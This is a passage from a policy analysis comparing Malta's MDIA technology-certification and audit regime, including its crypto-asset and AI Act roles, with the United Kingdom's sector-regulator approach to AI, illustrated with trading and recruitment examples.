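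The kind of audit depends on how long the system has been running. A Type 1 audit examines whether a new system functions correctly. A Type 2 audit also uses live data and records to examine how the system has operated over a period. The firm's model has not yet launched, so it needs a Type 1 audit now, a Type 2 audit about six months after launch and another every year. A system that had already run for six months would go straight to a Type 2 audit under the MDIA's guidelines.

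The firm forwards the report to the MDIA with the second instalment of the fee. The MDIA reviews the auditor's opinion, checks whether the firm has fixed the problems in the letter of intent, and decides whether to issue a certificate. The certificate lasts two years. If the MDIA fails to decide within three months of an application, the application counts as refused in law, and the firm can appeal.

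| Question | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Does this kind of trading need a certificate? | The MFSA |
| What limits go into the blueprint? | The firm, within any limits set by law or by the MFSA |
| Are the firm and its owners fit for certification? | The MDIA |
| Who performs the audit? | The firm chooses, and the MDIA confirms competence |
| Does the code match the blueprint? | The auditor gives an opinion |
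| Does the system receive a certificate? | The MDIA |
| May the firm trade for clients? | The MFSA |

Suppose that, three months after launch, a faulty price feed shows a share at a tenth of its real price. The model places an order for €900,000 worth. The harness blocks the order and records its decision in the forensic node, and the administrator pauses trading until the feed works again. If the MFSA investigates, it can ask for the records. It can also ask the MDIA in writing to suspend or revoke the certificate, but the MFSA itself would decide what happens to the licence.

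The rules on later changes are less clear. Ellul and colleagues describe a new audit after every material change, but the 2019 guidelines were less strict. The guidelines allowed a firm that altered audited software to notify the MDIA within 30 days if the auditor and the technical administrator confirmed that their earlier statements still held. The Arrangements Act requires a further review when a change adds features that the existing assurances do not cover. A new major shareholder needed the MDIA's approval in advance.

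The guidelines also counted changes to data and training sets as material, but neither the approval nor the notification procedure listed them. For example, a firm might retrain a trading model every weekend on the latest prices. The model may then trade differently on Monday, even though its code has not changed. If the firm does not treat retraining as a change to the software, an auditor might not examine the effect until the next annual audit.

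### The definition of AI returns

Ellul and colleagues opposed a duty on all AI partly because the boundary between AI and other software is unclear. The MDIA still had to draw that boundary to decide which systems could apply for an AI certificate. Its guidelines test whether a system is based on datasets and has at least one of four qualities. They also list ten techniques, including neural networks, optimisation algorithms and expert systems (which apply knowledge supplied by human specialists).

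The criteria are very broad. One of the four qualities, the "production of results based on interpreting and processing data", describes much ordinary software. The MDIA could publish a list of AI that would never qualify, and an operator who is unsure can ask for a ruling and appeal it. Ellul and colleagues acknowledge that deciding what counts as AI is subjective and a challenge for the scheme.

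As long as certification is voluntary, an operator whose system falls outside the definition only misses the chance to get a certificate. What the definition covers matters much more once a lead authority makes the certificate compulsory.

Suppose the MFSA's order covers all automated trading, as an activity-based rule should. A second firm uses a program that sells any share that has fallen 5% in a day, a rule its founder chose from experience. The MDIA might decide that this logic does not rest on a dataset and refuse to consider the program for an AI certificate. The firm could not then meet the MFSA's condition, even though its program could still worsen a market fall. If the MFSA exempted the firm, the order would in effect become a rule about AI.

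A 2020 legal notice reduced this problem by allowing the MDIA to certify critical software whatever technique it uses. Ellul and colleagues also favoured a regulator with a remit wider than AI, because an AI-only authority would either miss similar software or have to stretch its definition of AI to cover nearly all software. The Maltese design can therefore avoid much of the definition problem, but it does so by making the list of eligible technologies matter less.

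### When the blueprint is poor

The investment firm's limit of €100,000 per order does not cap total spending. The model could place 200 orders of €90,000 each and spend €18 million in a few minutes. The daily loss limit would stop it only after the clients' holdings had fallen by 3%. The code would still match the blueprint exactly, and the harness would still work as described.

Cihon and colleagues distinguish two ways certification can fail. In "symbol-substance decoupling", the certificate is inaccurate because the system does not meet the criteria. In "means-ends decoupling", the system meets the criteria, but the criteria do not achieve what the scheme's designers wanted. Comparing code with a blueprint guards well against an inaccurate certificate, but it does not show that the limits in the blueprint protect anyone.

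The Maltese scheme includes some checks on the blueprint itself. The Arrangements Act requires a system to be fit for its declared purpose, and the auditor must confirm that it meets reasonable standards. The MDIA can refuse AI that does not satisfy the national ethical framework, and the audit objectives require the operator to assess harm to users and third parties. An alert auditor might well ask why the firm set no limit on total spending.

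However, these standards leave much to judgement. The 2019 guidelines include a question about a system's accuracy but set no minimum, and the MDIA lets operators design their own controls to meet its broad objectives. This flexibility is reasonable because an error rate that is tolerable in a music service would be alarming in a medical device. But someone who understands the activity must then set the limits. In the trading example this should be the MFSA, which could require a cap on total orders and let the auditor check that the code enforces it. If the MFSA only asks for a certificate, each authority may assume that the other has judged the financial risk.

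Cihon and colleagues were fairly positive about Malta's scheme. They thought it was highly feasible because a dedicated regulator already existed. They also thought the regulator's expertise could make inaccurate certificates less likely. They liked that each certificate covers a specific system in a specific use, and that the assessment includes the organisation and a responsible individual. This broader assessment could help the criteria serve their purpose.

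They relied on public documents and interviews because no one had applied for an AI certificate by May 2021, when they wrote. They left open whether the harness would contain failures and whether ethical disclosures in terms of service would be useful. Their judgement is therefore about the design, and is little guide to how well audits would find faults.

In research on other certification schemes, Cihon and colleagues report that certificates tend to be more accurate when qualified, independent assessors collect their own evidence and repeat their assessments. Malta's registered auditors and annual audits fit this finding. They also suggest that failing an assessment should have serious enough consequences that applicants make real changes. The MDIA must publish a refusal, with the main reasons, for three months, which could hurt a firm's reputation. But if certification is voluntary, a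 firm that is refused can usually keep running its system, and a firm that expects to fail need not apply. Firms have a much stronger reason to improve when a lead authority makes the certificate a condition of a licence.

### Regulator and promoter

The Malta Digital Innovation Authority (MDIA) describes itself as both the regulator and the promoter of innovative technologies. Besides certifying systems, it oversees the national AI strategy and funds scholarships for technology students. This double role comes from the MDIA Act, which requires it to "foster, promote and facilitate" the use of innovative technology and to protect the people who use it. When deciding whether to issue a certificate, the MDIA must consider the protection of the public, the promotion of innovation and Malta's reputation.

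These aims are often compatible. A bad failure of a certified trading system would harm both its clients and Malta's reputation, so even an enthusiastic promoter has a reason to be careful. An authority that works closely with developers may also learn about new techniques sooner than one that sees them only when something goes wrong.

The conflict is sharper when the MDIA discovers a fault after issuing a certificate. Revoking the certificate would protect users but would also publicise a failure of the national programme. Refusing a certificate may drive away a company that the government hoped to attract. The MDIA is also under financial pressure, because it must cover its costs from its own revenue as far as practicable, and part of that revenue comes from applicants' fees.

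The Act offers some protection against these pressures. The MDIA must generally act independently, its board members must declare conflicts of interest, and firms can appeal against its decisions. But appeals mainly help firms that think the MDIA has been too strict, and a client who thinks it has been too lenient may never see the audit report. The minister also appoints the board for renewable terms of up to three years and can give the MDIA general policy directions.

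A lead authority could give a more independent view, since it has its own duties to investors, patients or passengers and can refuse permission even if the MDIA has issued a certificate. It would need enough technical knowledge to question the MDIA's work. The joint board is less likely to question that work, because its functions include developing Malta as a hub for innovative technology.

The MDIA's double role has become more important as its powers have grown. Mondaq's *Malta takes the next step in AI regulation* (2025) reports that new legal notices gave the MDIA supervisory and enforcement roles under the EU AI Act. It now has to enforce mandatory rules against some of the kinds of firms it tries to attract.

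## What Malta's authorities did with the system, 2018 to 2026

The financial regulator, the MFSA, required firms that deal in crypto-assets to undergo audits under the MDIA's guidelines until the end of 2023, and then kept only its own IT audit. The MFSA's rules provide most of the evidence about how the Maltese system worked in practice. In 2025 the government gave the MDIA a different role, as the main enforcer of EU rules on AI.

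### Systems audits for crypto-asset firms

A firm that advises on crypto-assets, holds them for customers or runs an exchange in Malta needs a licence from the MFSA. BDO Malta, an accounting firm that sells systems audits, says this requirement began on 1 November 2018. The MFSA first issued the rulebook chapter with the detailed conditions in February 2019. The market was small. Mondaq's *34 prospective Virtual Financial Asset (VFA) Service Providers submit letter of intent* reports that 21 of the 34 firms that submitted letters were exchanges. All 34 had been operating under transitional rules that expired in October 2019.

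That month the MFSA proposed a stricter rule in its *Consultation Document on Circular to Virtual Financial Asset Service Providers* (2019). Every applicant would have to appoint a systems auditor registered with the MDIA, even if the applicant had no innovative technology arrangement (the Maltese term for a system the MDIA can certify). The MFSA argued that an auditor had to understand blockchains, ordinary IT and how they interact. The auditor's report would go to both authorities. The MFSA also said it might later require full certification, depending on a firm's complexity, its risks and how much its business relied on the system.

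Firms had ten days to respond. The MFSA then concluded that some of its rules might be too prescriptive, and in December it divided firms into two groups. The MFSA's *Circular to Virtual Financial Asset Service Providers in relation to Amendments* (2019) required a firm to have a registered systems auditor from 1 February 2020 if it had an innovative technology arrangement or its infrastructure interacted with one "in some way or form", for example through a crypto wallet. Other firms needed only an IT audit, because the MFSA thought the full controls would be disproportionate for them.

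The MFSA had attached the duty to a licensed activity, but the type of audit depended on the firm's technology. Two firms could give clients the same advice about crypto-assets, one using software that reads transactions directly from a blockchain and the other buying the same data from a supplier. The first would probably need a systems audit and the second an IT audit. Firms appointed their own IT auditors, who had to confirm that the firms belonged in the lighter group.

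Firms had to have their systems audited when they applied and every year afterwards. Auditors followed the MDIA's guidelines and control objectives, as well as the MFSA's guidance on cyber security. All firms also had to keep a "live audit log" of their systems' activity, based on the MDIA's guidelines for forensic nodes, and name a senior person who could answer requests for information. MDIA certification was voluntary, and that person had to register with the MDIA as a technical administrator only if the system was certified.

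The MFSA also dropped a rule that exchanges must be able to identify orders placed by algorithms, but it kept a more general safeguard. Its *Virtual Financial Assets Rulebook Chapter 3* (2021) required exchanges to reject orders that were clearly erroneous or exceeded preset limits on price and volume. This was an activity-based rule, since it applied whether a person or a program placed the order. It also meant that an exchange could not leave such limits out of its blueprint, although the MFSA did not specify what they should be.

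### The plan to make certification compulsory

On 10 March 2021 the MFSA and the MDIA jointly proposed requiring any crypto-asset firm with an innovative technology arrangement to hold a certificate as a condition of its licence. They argued in the MFSA's *Consultation Document on ITA Certification with MDIA* (2021) that reliance on blockchain-type systems increased certain technological risks, and that a certificate would add "regulatory certainty, user-trust and oversight".

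A firm that believed its system did not qualify would have to send the MDIA a blueprint and ask for a ruling, instead of relying on its IT auditor's confirmation. The MDIA could decide that all, part or none of the system was an innovative technology arrangement. If none of it was, the firm would need only an IT audit. If part of it was, the firm would need a certificate for that part. The MDIA would therefore decide which firms the condition covered, which the 2019 rule had left to auditors paid by the firms.

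New applicants would have to comply as soon as the MFSA published the rules. A licensed firm that knew its system qualified would have three months to obtain a certificate, if its audit found no major issues. A licensed firm that believed its system did not qualify would have three months to present a ruling from the MDIA. If the ruling went against the firm, it would have nine months from the ruling to submit an audit report and obtain the certificate. Firms that had already started an application would have similar periods, counted from the date of their licence.

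Under this timetable, a licensed exchange that accepted that its system qualified would have three months to obtain a certificate, while one that wrongly denied it could have up to a year. The longer period had a practical justification, because a firm expecting an IT audit might have no systems audit to show. But it also gave firms an incentive to ask for a ruling even when they expected to lose.

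The MDIA offered to waive its certification fees for the first two years, though the firm would presumably still have had to pay its auditor. The firm could limit other costs by using one machine as both the forensic node and the live audit log, and by making one employee responsible for both.

An applicant that failed to obtain a certificate could not complete its licensing. The MDIA would give it a remediation plan, and repeatedly failing to carry out the plan would be grounds for shelving the application. A firm that already had a licence might have to stop all its crypto-asset business. The MDIA's decision would therefore have been almost decisive. The MFSA could still refuse a licence to a firm with a certificate, but it did not plan to license a firm that lacked a certificate the MDIA required.

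The MFSA appears never to have adopted the plan. The consultation closed on 30 March 2021, and neither authority appears to have published a response. The MFSA revised its rulebook on 1 July, but its *Circular to the Industry in Relation to the Publication of the VFASP* (2021) covered quarterly returns and reporting deadlines and did not mention certification. In October the rulebook still required a systems audit, and its list of revisions included no certification duty. An undated BDO Malta page also described certification as voluntary. The MFSA could have required a certificate from an individual firm without changing the rulebook, but it seems not to have introduced a general requirement.

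It is also unclear why the plan went no further. Firms might have objected to the cost, or the authorities might have changed their minds, but without a published response there is no good basis for choosing between them.

In 2021 the MFSA took over one part of the technical framework, when its *Live Audit Log Guidelines* replaced the MDIA's forensic node guidelines as the standard for crypto-asset firms' logs.

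### The end of the systems audit

The EU's Markets in Crypto-AssetsRegulation came into force in 2023, with common rules that would apply to crypto-asset firms from 30 December 2024. The MFSA decided to change its own rules early to give firms time to adapt. Its *Consultation on Changes to Chapter 3 of the Virtual Financial Assets Rulebook* (2023) listed the proposed changes that September and linked the new capital and outsourcing rules to specific EU requirements. On the systems audit, the MFSA wrote only that the requirement "has been removed".

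The change took effect on 1 January 2024, under the MFSA's *Circular to VFA Service Providers on Updates to Chapter 3* (2023). The stated aim of the amendments as a whole was to align with EU law. The MFSA gave no separate reason for dropping the systems audit, and did not claim that the audits had failed or that EU law prohibited them.

Every licensed crypto-asset firm now needed an IT auditor, whatever technology it used. Under the MFSA's *Virtual Financial Assets Rulebook Chapter 3* (2024), the auditor must follow recognised standards and the MFSA's guidelines, and immediately report any likely material breach of the law. The MFSA can object to a firm's choice of auditor or require a second audit by someone else.

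According to BDO Malta's *Circular to VFA Service Providers on Updates to Chapter 3*, the IT audit covers areas such as technology risk, outside suppliers, system changes and business continuity. These mainly concern how a firm manages its IT, whereas the systems audit compared the firm's code with the blueprint. A firm could have good backups and careful update procedures while its code did something different from what the firm had told customers.

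In one respect, the 2024 rule fits the activity-based argument better than the rule it replaced, because two advisers with the same licence now have the same audit duty even if only one uses a blockchain. But the MFSA achieved this by removing the technology regulator from the process. Malta's experience therefore suggests that an authority can keep activity-based duties without keeping a shared technology regulator.

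The MFSA's *Consultation on Changes to Chapter 2 of the Virtual Financial Assets Rulebook* (2023) also proposed to end systems audits for firms that issue crypto-assets. An issuer would instead disclose the outcome of any technology audits in its white paper, the document that describes the asset to buyers. An issuer that had commissioned no audit would have nothing to disclose, so this would protect buyers much less than a compulsory check.

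### The COVID tracing app

Outside finance, Ellul and colleagues give the example of Malta's COVID tracing app, COVID Alert Malta, which the government launched in September 2020. They write that the health authority had the app audited through the MDIA. Phones with the app exchanged random codes over Bluetooth. If a user tested positive and chose to share this, the app warned people whose phones had been within two metres of that user's phone for more than 15 minutes.

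The Ministry for Health set those limits, and an auditor could check that the app applied them correctly and protected users' data. The app followed a fixed rule and did not need AI, but an error could still have sent some people for unnecessary tests or failed to warn others. A regulator responsible only for AI might have had no role in checking it.

However, several accounts also describe the MDIA as one of the app's developers. *COVID Alert Malta app to be made interoperable with other EU states* (Azzopardi, 2021) attributes the app to the MDIA and the Malta Information Technology Agency (MITA), which runs government IT. Corriere di Malta adds the health ministry, and the app's own description, reposted on AppSpy's *COVID Alert Malta*, names all three bodies as joint developers. MITA reported it had helped the public health authorities implement the app.

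The MDIA's contribution is not clear from any of these accounts. It may have helped to design or build the software, or people may have counted its work on the audit as part of development. If it helped to build the app, it was organising a check on its own work, and the audit's value would depend on how independent the auditor was. The case shows that a health authority could call on the MDIA, but it is weak evidence that the authority received an independent assessment.

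The data protection commissioner did check the app's legal basis, its security and how long it kept data, according to MaltaToday's *COVID-19 app passed privacy assessment, commissioner says*. By mid-January 2021, about 19% of the population had downloaded the app, as Azzopardi reported, and users had contacted the health authorities 1,071 times after receiving an alert. These figures show that people used the app, but they don't measure how accurate its alerts were.

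### From certificates to four levels of recognition

The MDIA was also rethinking certification. In 2022 it held consultation sessions on a forthcoming "Technology Assurance Assessment Framework", as the MDIA (2023) reported. It has since replaced its original voluntary certification with the Technology Assessment Recognition Framework, according to the MDIA's *Annual Report & Financial Statements* for 2025. A government service page, *The Technology Assessment Recognition Framework (TARF)*, which the government updated in April 2026, sets out four levels:

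| Level | Assessment | What the applicant receives |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Self-assessment designed for a particular sector | Acknowledgement of participation |
| 1 | Technology Sandbox, a programme for developing and testing a system with the MDIA's guidance | Mark of credit |
| 2 | Technology review | Mark of credit |
| 3 | Technology assurance | Certification |

The framework covers traditional as well as new technology, so a lead authority could require the same level of assurance from every firm that performs an activity, even firms whose programs follow simple fixed rules.

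Applicants can choose the level and controls they want to be assessed against, though the MDIA can ask them to change their choice. Applicants for Level 2 or 3 must still submit a blueprint and pass fit-and-proper checks. The published timetable allows 30 days from a full application to approval.

The lower levels let a small firm start cheaply and work towards a certificate, but they make it easier to misunderstand what a firm has achieved. Level 0 involves no independent assessment, and a mark of credit can follow either a sandbox programme or a review. A hospital regulator that wanted independent evidence about diagnostic software would therefore have to specify the level and the controls, not just ask for "recognition". Lead authorities are among the framework's intended users, but the service page lists none that requires it.

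### Staff, cases and auditors

The MDIA reported 44 employees in 2025, up 37.5% on the year before. Sixteen of them, about 36%, had technical or specialised roles. The organisation also worked on scholarships, coding events, a digital identity wallet and a high-performance computer for businesses and researchers, so only some of these people could have been available to assess systems.

Ten sandbox applications were active during the year. Two participants were continuing from earlier years and three completed the programme. Of the other five applicants, two joined, one withdrew and two were still awaiting a decision at the end of the year. The MDIA also handled nine applications under its scheme for individual technical experts, granting two new approvals and six renewals and rejecting one application. In its account of the recognition framework, the MDIA gives no figure for assessments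 at Level 2 or 3, where a lead authority would be most likely to look for strong evidence.

The MDIA signed eight memoranda of understanding in 2025, with bodies including the police, the Chamber of Engineers and the Institute of Tourism Studies. They mostly concerned skills, events and support for business. None was with a financial, health or transport regulator, although the 2018 Act's rules on lead and supporting authorities depend on such agreements. The MDIA may already have had agreements with those regulators.

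Systems auditors were also scarce. In an undated notice, the MDIA announced Fact Technologies as the fifth it had approved. BDO Malta, which joined the register in 2019, later described itself as the only business from the first group to have its status reconfirmed. BDO also reported that participants in a sandbox run by the MDIA and the Malta Gaming Authority had to go through a similar assurance process, so the MFSA was not the only authority to use these auditors.

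A compulsory annual audit is hard to sustain with so few auditors. If one leaves the market or has a conflict of interest, its clients may struggle to find a replacement. Auditors also need enough work to justify the cost of registration, and the MFSA removed an important source of that work when it ended the systems audit.

A larger country could probably support more auditors, so this shortage is not a decisive objection to the design. But it would also have more firms to audit and more authorities to coordinate, and Malta's experience provides little evidence of how well a technology regulator would manage that. It does show that a lead authority can add a technology regulator's methods to its licence conditions fairly quickly and remove them just as easily.

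Much less is recorded about whether the audits worked. There seem to be no published figures on how many faults the auditors found, how many firms fixed them or whether customers lost less money as a result. The audits also did little to test Malta's approach to AI, because the MFSA's requirement was aimed at blockchain systems, and Cihon and colleagues found that no one had applied for an AI certificate by May 2021.

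### The MDIA as an AI enforcer

On 10 October 2025 the Government of Malta published Legal Notice 226, the *Artificial Intelligence Regulations, 2025*. It made the MDIA the market surveillance authority for the EU AI Act, with power to check AI systems and act against violations, unless another law gives the job to a different body. A companion notice made the data protection commissioner responsible for high-risk AI in law enforcement, border control, justice, democratic processes and emergency call handling, according to the IDPC's *AI Regulations come into force* (2025).

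The MDIA also became the notifying authority, which designates the independent organisations that assess AI systems under EU law. The National Accreditation Board assesses and monitors those organisations. The 2018 scheme had no second body to judge assessors' competence.

Under Malta's regulations, the MDIA can fine a business up to €350,000 or 1% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It can add €12,000 for each day the violation continues, and the EU AI Act has separate penalties. Malta's limits for public bodies are much lower, at €50,000 plus €50 a day. A ministry that used an unlawful system for a year would face at most €18,250 in daily penalties, which is unlikely to be much of a deterrent.

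The MDIA and the MFSA must coordinate on high-risk AI that financial institutions use or supply. The MDIA must "seek to report" anything it finds that may be relevant to the MFSA's prudential supervision, which concerns whether firms are financially sound. The MFSA must give the MDIA any information the MDIA requests for market surveillance. Similar coordination applies to regulators of products that contain high-risk AI.

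If a Maltese bank uses a high-risk AI model to decide who can borrow, the 2025 regulations let the MDIA investigate the model without waiting for the MFSA to require a check, which the 2018 design did not allow. The MDIA can also penalise the bank for breaking the AI Act, while the MFSA still decides what happens to the bank's licence.

The duty to report may not cover everything the MFSA would want to know. For example, a finding that the bank's model unfairly rejected women might have little prudential relevance if the model forecasts defaults well. The regulations give bodies that protect fundamental rights separate powers over discrimination by high-risk AI, planned to start on 2 August 2026. The MDIA might therefore need to contact one of these bodies as well as the MFSA.

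## The United Kingdom: sector regulators without an AI law

The United Kingdom also leaves AI largely to existing authorities, but it has no equivalent of the MDIA. A British regulator that wants to know how an AI system works must use its own staff and powers, or get the firm to commission a report. The government has tried to help by issuing shared principles and encouraging a private market in technical checks.

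### Five principles and no new regulator

*A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), a white paper from Rishi Sunak's Conservative government, set out five principles for AI in every sector. AI should be safe and secure, suitably transparent, and fair. Someone should be accountable for it, and people should be able to contest its decisions and obtain redress.

The government asked existing regulators to apply these principles within their remits, without putting the principles into law. It chose this approach because the regulators knew the risks in their own fields. It pointed out that a chatbot poses very different risks when summarising an article than when giving medical advice. This reasoning is close to the argument of Ellul and colleagues, although the principles apply only to AI.

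The white paper defined AI as software that is adaptive (it learns from data, which can make its results hard to explain) and autonomous. The definition mattered less than Malta's because no certificate or penalty depended on it.

The government illustrated how the rules overlap with a hypothetical insurer that sets premiums with an algorithm. Data protection, equality, consumer and financial services rules could all apply, and the government accepted that such a firm might struggle to work out which ones were relevant. It also acknowledged that some regulators had little AI expertise, that no regulator's remit covered some risks, and that a regulator might expand its own role to fill a gap.

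In response, the government proposed to carry out some functions centrally. Officials would monitor the framework, assess risks across the economy, look for gaps and support trials of new products. They would not examine a particular system on a regulator's behalf, which the MDIA can do. The government also ruled out a new AI regulator.

The government expected to introduce a legal duty on regulators later to have "due regard" to the principles, but would drop the idea if the voluntary arrangement worked. The duty would have applied to regulators, not firms, and would not have enabled a regulator to inspect software if it could not already do so.

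### A promised bill and its postponement

By November 2023 the government was setting up a central AI risk function, according to Bristows' *AI Governance Update*. In February 2024 it asked the main regulators to publish their plans for AI by the end of April. It also offered £10 million to improve their skills and tools, the same amount as the regulators' fund it had cited in 2018.

*Governance of AI*, a 2024 report by the House of Commons science committee, found that regulators had begun to apply the principles in their own sectors. The committee also thought that £10 million was clearly too little. Firms could learn what each regulator intended to do from its plan, but no plan could cover a field without a regulator.

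Some regulators also work together through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum. Its four members, according to Holmes in *The urgent need for UK AI legislation now*, are the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, and the authorities for competition, financial conduct and communications. The forum can help them avoid giving firms contradictory advice, but it has no powers of its own over firms. The Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), which enforces discrimination law, is not a member.

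Labour won power in July 2024 and promised legislation on developers of "the most powerful artificial intelligence models", according to Edwards and Bond's *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*. The legislation would have added a technology-based rule to a system that mostly regulates activities, but it would probably have done little about an ordinary program that ranks job applicants.

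The bill did not appear, and the King's Speech of May 2026, which listed the government's planned laws, did not mention one. DLA Piper's *The King's Speech 2026* (2026) notes that ministers chose to deal with AI through reforms of particular sectors, such as a legal framework for police use of facial recognition. Self-driving vehicles already had their own statute.

Ministers' tone changed that autumn. A government spokesperson warned against assuming that existing rules would always be enough, according to Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026). In October the government proposed a new clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The clause would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their systems, according to Smith's *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026).

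On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed four principles for an international agreement on advanced AI. One was that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks, perhaps from inside their laboratories, according to the transcript in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). Burnham hopes to secure the agreement at a G20 summit in November 2027. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that he wants common principles before further national legislation, and that the government has no timetable for an AI bill.

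### Missing regulators, powers and staff

The most extensive recent evidence on gaps comes from *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by the Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members are drawn from both Houses of Parliament. The report draws on more than 70 written submissions and ten sessions of oral evidence. The witnesses included academics, campaigners, technology firms, regulators and the AI minister. Such evidence is useful for finding gaps, but it cannot show how many people they harm.

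At least 13 British regulators have some responsibility for AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*, and none specialises in it. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of data and AI, told a parliamentary committee in October 2025 that employment, recruitment and much of the public sector had no regulator, Computer Weekly reported. The committee also heard that education has regulators but their remit does not cover the technology schools use, according to the UK Parliament transcript.

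The gap in the public sector already matters. The National Audit Office, which audits government spending, surveyed 87 public bodies in 2023 and found that 37% had deployed AI and about 70% described a lack of skills as a barrier. The survey covered government's use of AI, not its regulation, but it suggests that many public bodies would also struggle to check their own systems.

Other fields have a regulator that lacks the necessary powers. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) concludes that regulators cannot test AI systems before release or block those that pose unacceptable risks. This overstates the problem in medicine, where many devices need outside approval before sale, but it describes most other fields well. The AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, depends on developers' cooperation.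 The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in the safeguards for such models, including the lack of statutory access to the models.

Regulators need staff to use their powers. Computer Weekly reported from a hearing in February 2026 that the EHRC's budget had stayed at £17.1 million since 2012. Inflation has therefore reduced what it can do, while its work on AI has grown. The EHRC uses this budget to deal with all kinds of discrimination by employers, landlords, shops and public bodies.

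Regulators may also have to balance conflicting aims. The Joint Committee on Human Rights asked three of them how they reconciled safety with a new duty to support economic growth. For example, a regulator that stopped employers from using a popular hiring tool would protect applicants but might appear to hold back a growing industry.

### Automated recruitment

A recruitment tool trained on hiring records from companies that mostly chose men can learn to favour CVs that resemble those men's. The peer Lord Holmes has warned that this kind of data already excludes people unfairly and that no specific law governs AI in employment decisions, according to Computer Weekly's *Lords Holmes warns of increasingly urgent need to regulate AI*.

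While the firm is building the tool, the ICO can examine how it uses personal data. The EHRC has less influence at this point, because the main duties in equality law fall on employers. Nobody has to approve the tool before the firm sells it.

In November 2024 the ICO published the results of voluntary audits of several suppliers like this one, with almost 300 recommendations. Some tools let recruiters filter out applicants with certain protected characteristics, and others guessed an applicant's gender or ethnicity from their name.

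A retailer then buys the tool. Data protection law generally requires it to assess the risks of such software before use, but no authority requires independent evidence that the tool treats men and women fairly. The retailer could test the tool for bias itself if it knew applicants' sex and ethnicity. Data protection law discourages firms from collecting more sensitive data than they need, although it makes an exception for monitoring equality. A cautious retailer that missed the exception might not collect this data, and so could not discover the bias.

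Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for jobs, and the tool shortlists 200 men and 120 women. The rates are 20% and 12%, so 80 more women would have been shortlisted at the men's rate. Under the Equality Act 2010, a policy that puts women at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless the employer can justify it. Parliament wrote this rule into the statute, so it is more secure than the American effects test for lending was.

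However, a woman rejected by the tool may not know that software was involved, and she cannot see the two rates. If the decision was fully automated, data protection law entitles her to information about it and a chance to contest it. The retailer might reply that it was not fully automated because a manager approved the shortlist. The Joint Committee on Human Rights argues that having a person somewhere in the process does not amount to meaningful human involvement, and wants the law to be clearer about this.

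If she does suspect discrimination, she can bring a claim in an employment tribunal, where she will need evidence about the tool. The EHRC could investigate the retailer or support her case, but it can take on only a small share of possible cases. The ICO could investigate the use of her data, and Holmes notes that it can now compel technical audits. This comes close to Malta's hand-off, because a public authority can require an unwilling firm to provide technical evidence.

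If she wins, the tribunal can order the retailer to compensate her, but 50 other employers may still be using the same tool. No authority has a general power to withdraw a tool on the grounds that it discriminates. The retailer may have signed a contract that leaves it with all the liability. The Joint Committee on Human Rights criticises developers for passing on liability in this way to customers who are less able to find or prevent the fault.

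Some public body could therefore act at most stages, so Birtwistle's statement that recruitment has no regulator needs some qualification. But recruitment has no lead authority. The ICO deals with data and the EHRC with equality, and neither can require a certificate before hiring software is sold or used.

### The government's case for flexibility

The government argued in 2023 that rigid legislation could hold back innovation and make it harder to respond as AI changed. The argument has some force, because Parliament would have been writing for the systems of 2023, and AI has changed greatly since then. Small companies would also have found detailed rules harder to comply with, and the government noted that the vast majority of digital technology businesses had fewer than 50 employees.

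A regulator can revise guidance without waiting for Parliament. This works best where a strong statute supports the guidance, as in finance and medicine. In recruitment, better guidance might help careful employers, but it would not give anyone the power to test a tool before sale. The flexible approach has also been slow to close the gaps that the government described in 2023. In September 2026, the AI minister told MPs that the government was still examining how existing institutions and rules needed to respond (Narayan, 2026).

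In its formal reply to the Joint Committee on Human Rights on 20 November, the government stressed the continuing role of specialist regulators, Business Quarter reported. The committee wants an AI bill and a single statutory body that can set codes of practice and punish wrongdoing. It agrees that low-risk systems should face fewer demands, so the dispute is mainly about high-risk uses, which the committee wants approved in advance.

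The regulators who gave evidence in February 2026 preferred a body that would coordinate their work, according to Computer Weekly. Lord Holmes has proposed an AI authority that would look for gaps between regulators' responsibilities. Either body could have spotted the lack of a regulator for recruitment fairly quickly, but Parliament would still have had to give someone the power to fill the gap.

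### A voluntary market for assurance

In September 2025 the UK government published its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, a plan for private firms that check other companies' AI. The roadmap counted 524 companies in the whole AI assurance market in 2024 and estimated that they added £1.01 billion to the economy. It forecast that this figure would reach £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption were removed. Independent assessors made up a fairly small part of the market, which also includes firms that sell companies tools and advice for checking their own systems.

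The government admitted that the quality of these services was unclear. None of the existing certificates in AI assurance skills came from an organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation body. The government also cited research by the World Privacy Forum suggesting that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm. It considered several ways to raise standards:

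| What an outsider would vouch for | The government's decision in 2025 |
|---|---|
| The individual assessor's skills | Start here, with a code of ethics and a skills framework, and perhaps certification later |
| The method, such as a bias audit | Wait until the market and its technical standards are more mature |
| The assurance firm | Wait, though UKAS was piloting accreditation for some certifiers |
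| The AI system itself | Outside the scope of the plan |

In Malta, the MDIA certified the AI system itself for a named purpose. The British plan could produce well-qualified assessors without giving a job applicant any information about the tool that rejected her. The UKAS pilot concerned certificates for AI management systems, which are the procedures an organisation uses to control its AI. A software firm with excellent procedures could still sell a tool that shortlists too few women.

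The government promised £11 million for new assurance methods and convened a consortium to develop the assurance profession. BCS, the professional body for IT, chairs it, according to techUK's *One year on* (2026). The consortium also has to work out what information assessors need, because companies often refuse to share it. They may want to protect trade secrets or have other priorities. An assessor without legal powers can turn down the job or rely on what the client provides.

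Demand for AI assurance can grow without a legal requirement. The trade association techUK reports that investors ask for assurance evidence, insurers consider it when they offer cover, and buyers have begun to put AI governance into contracts (techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*). A large retailer, for example, could insist on an audit of a hiring tool. But investors, insurers and buyers mainly want to avoid their own losses. If rejected applicants rarely discover discrimination, they will rarely sue, and the retailer's insurer will have little reason to demand a thorough test for bias.

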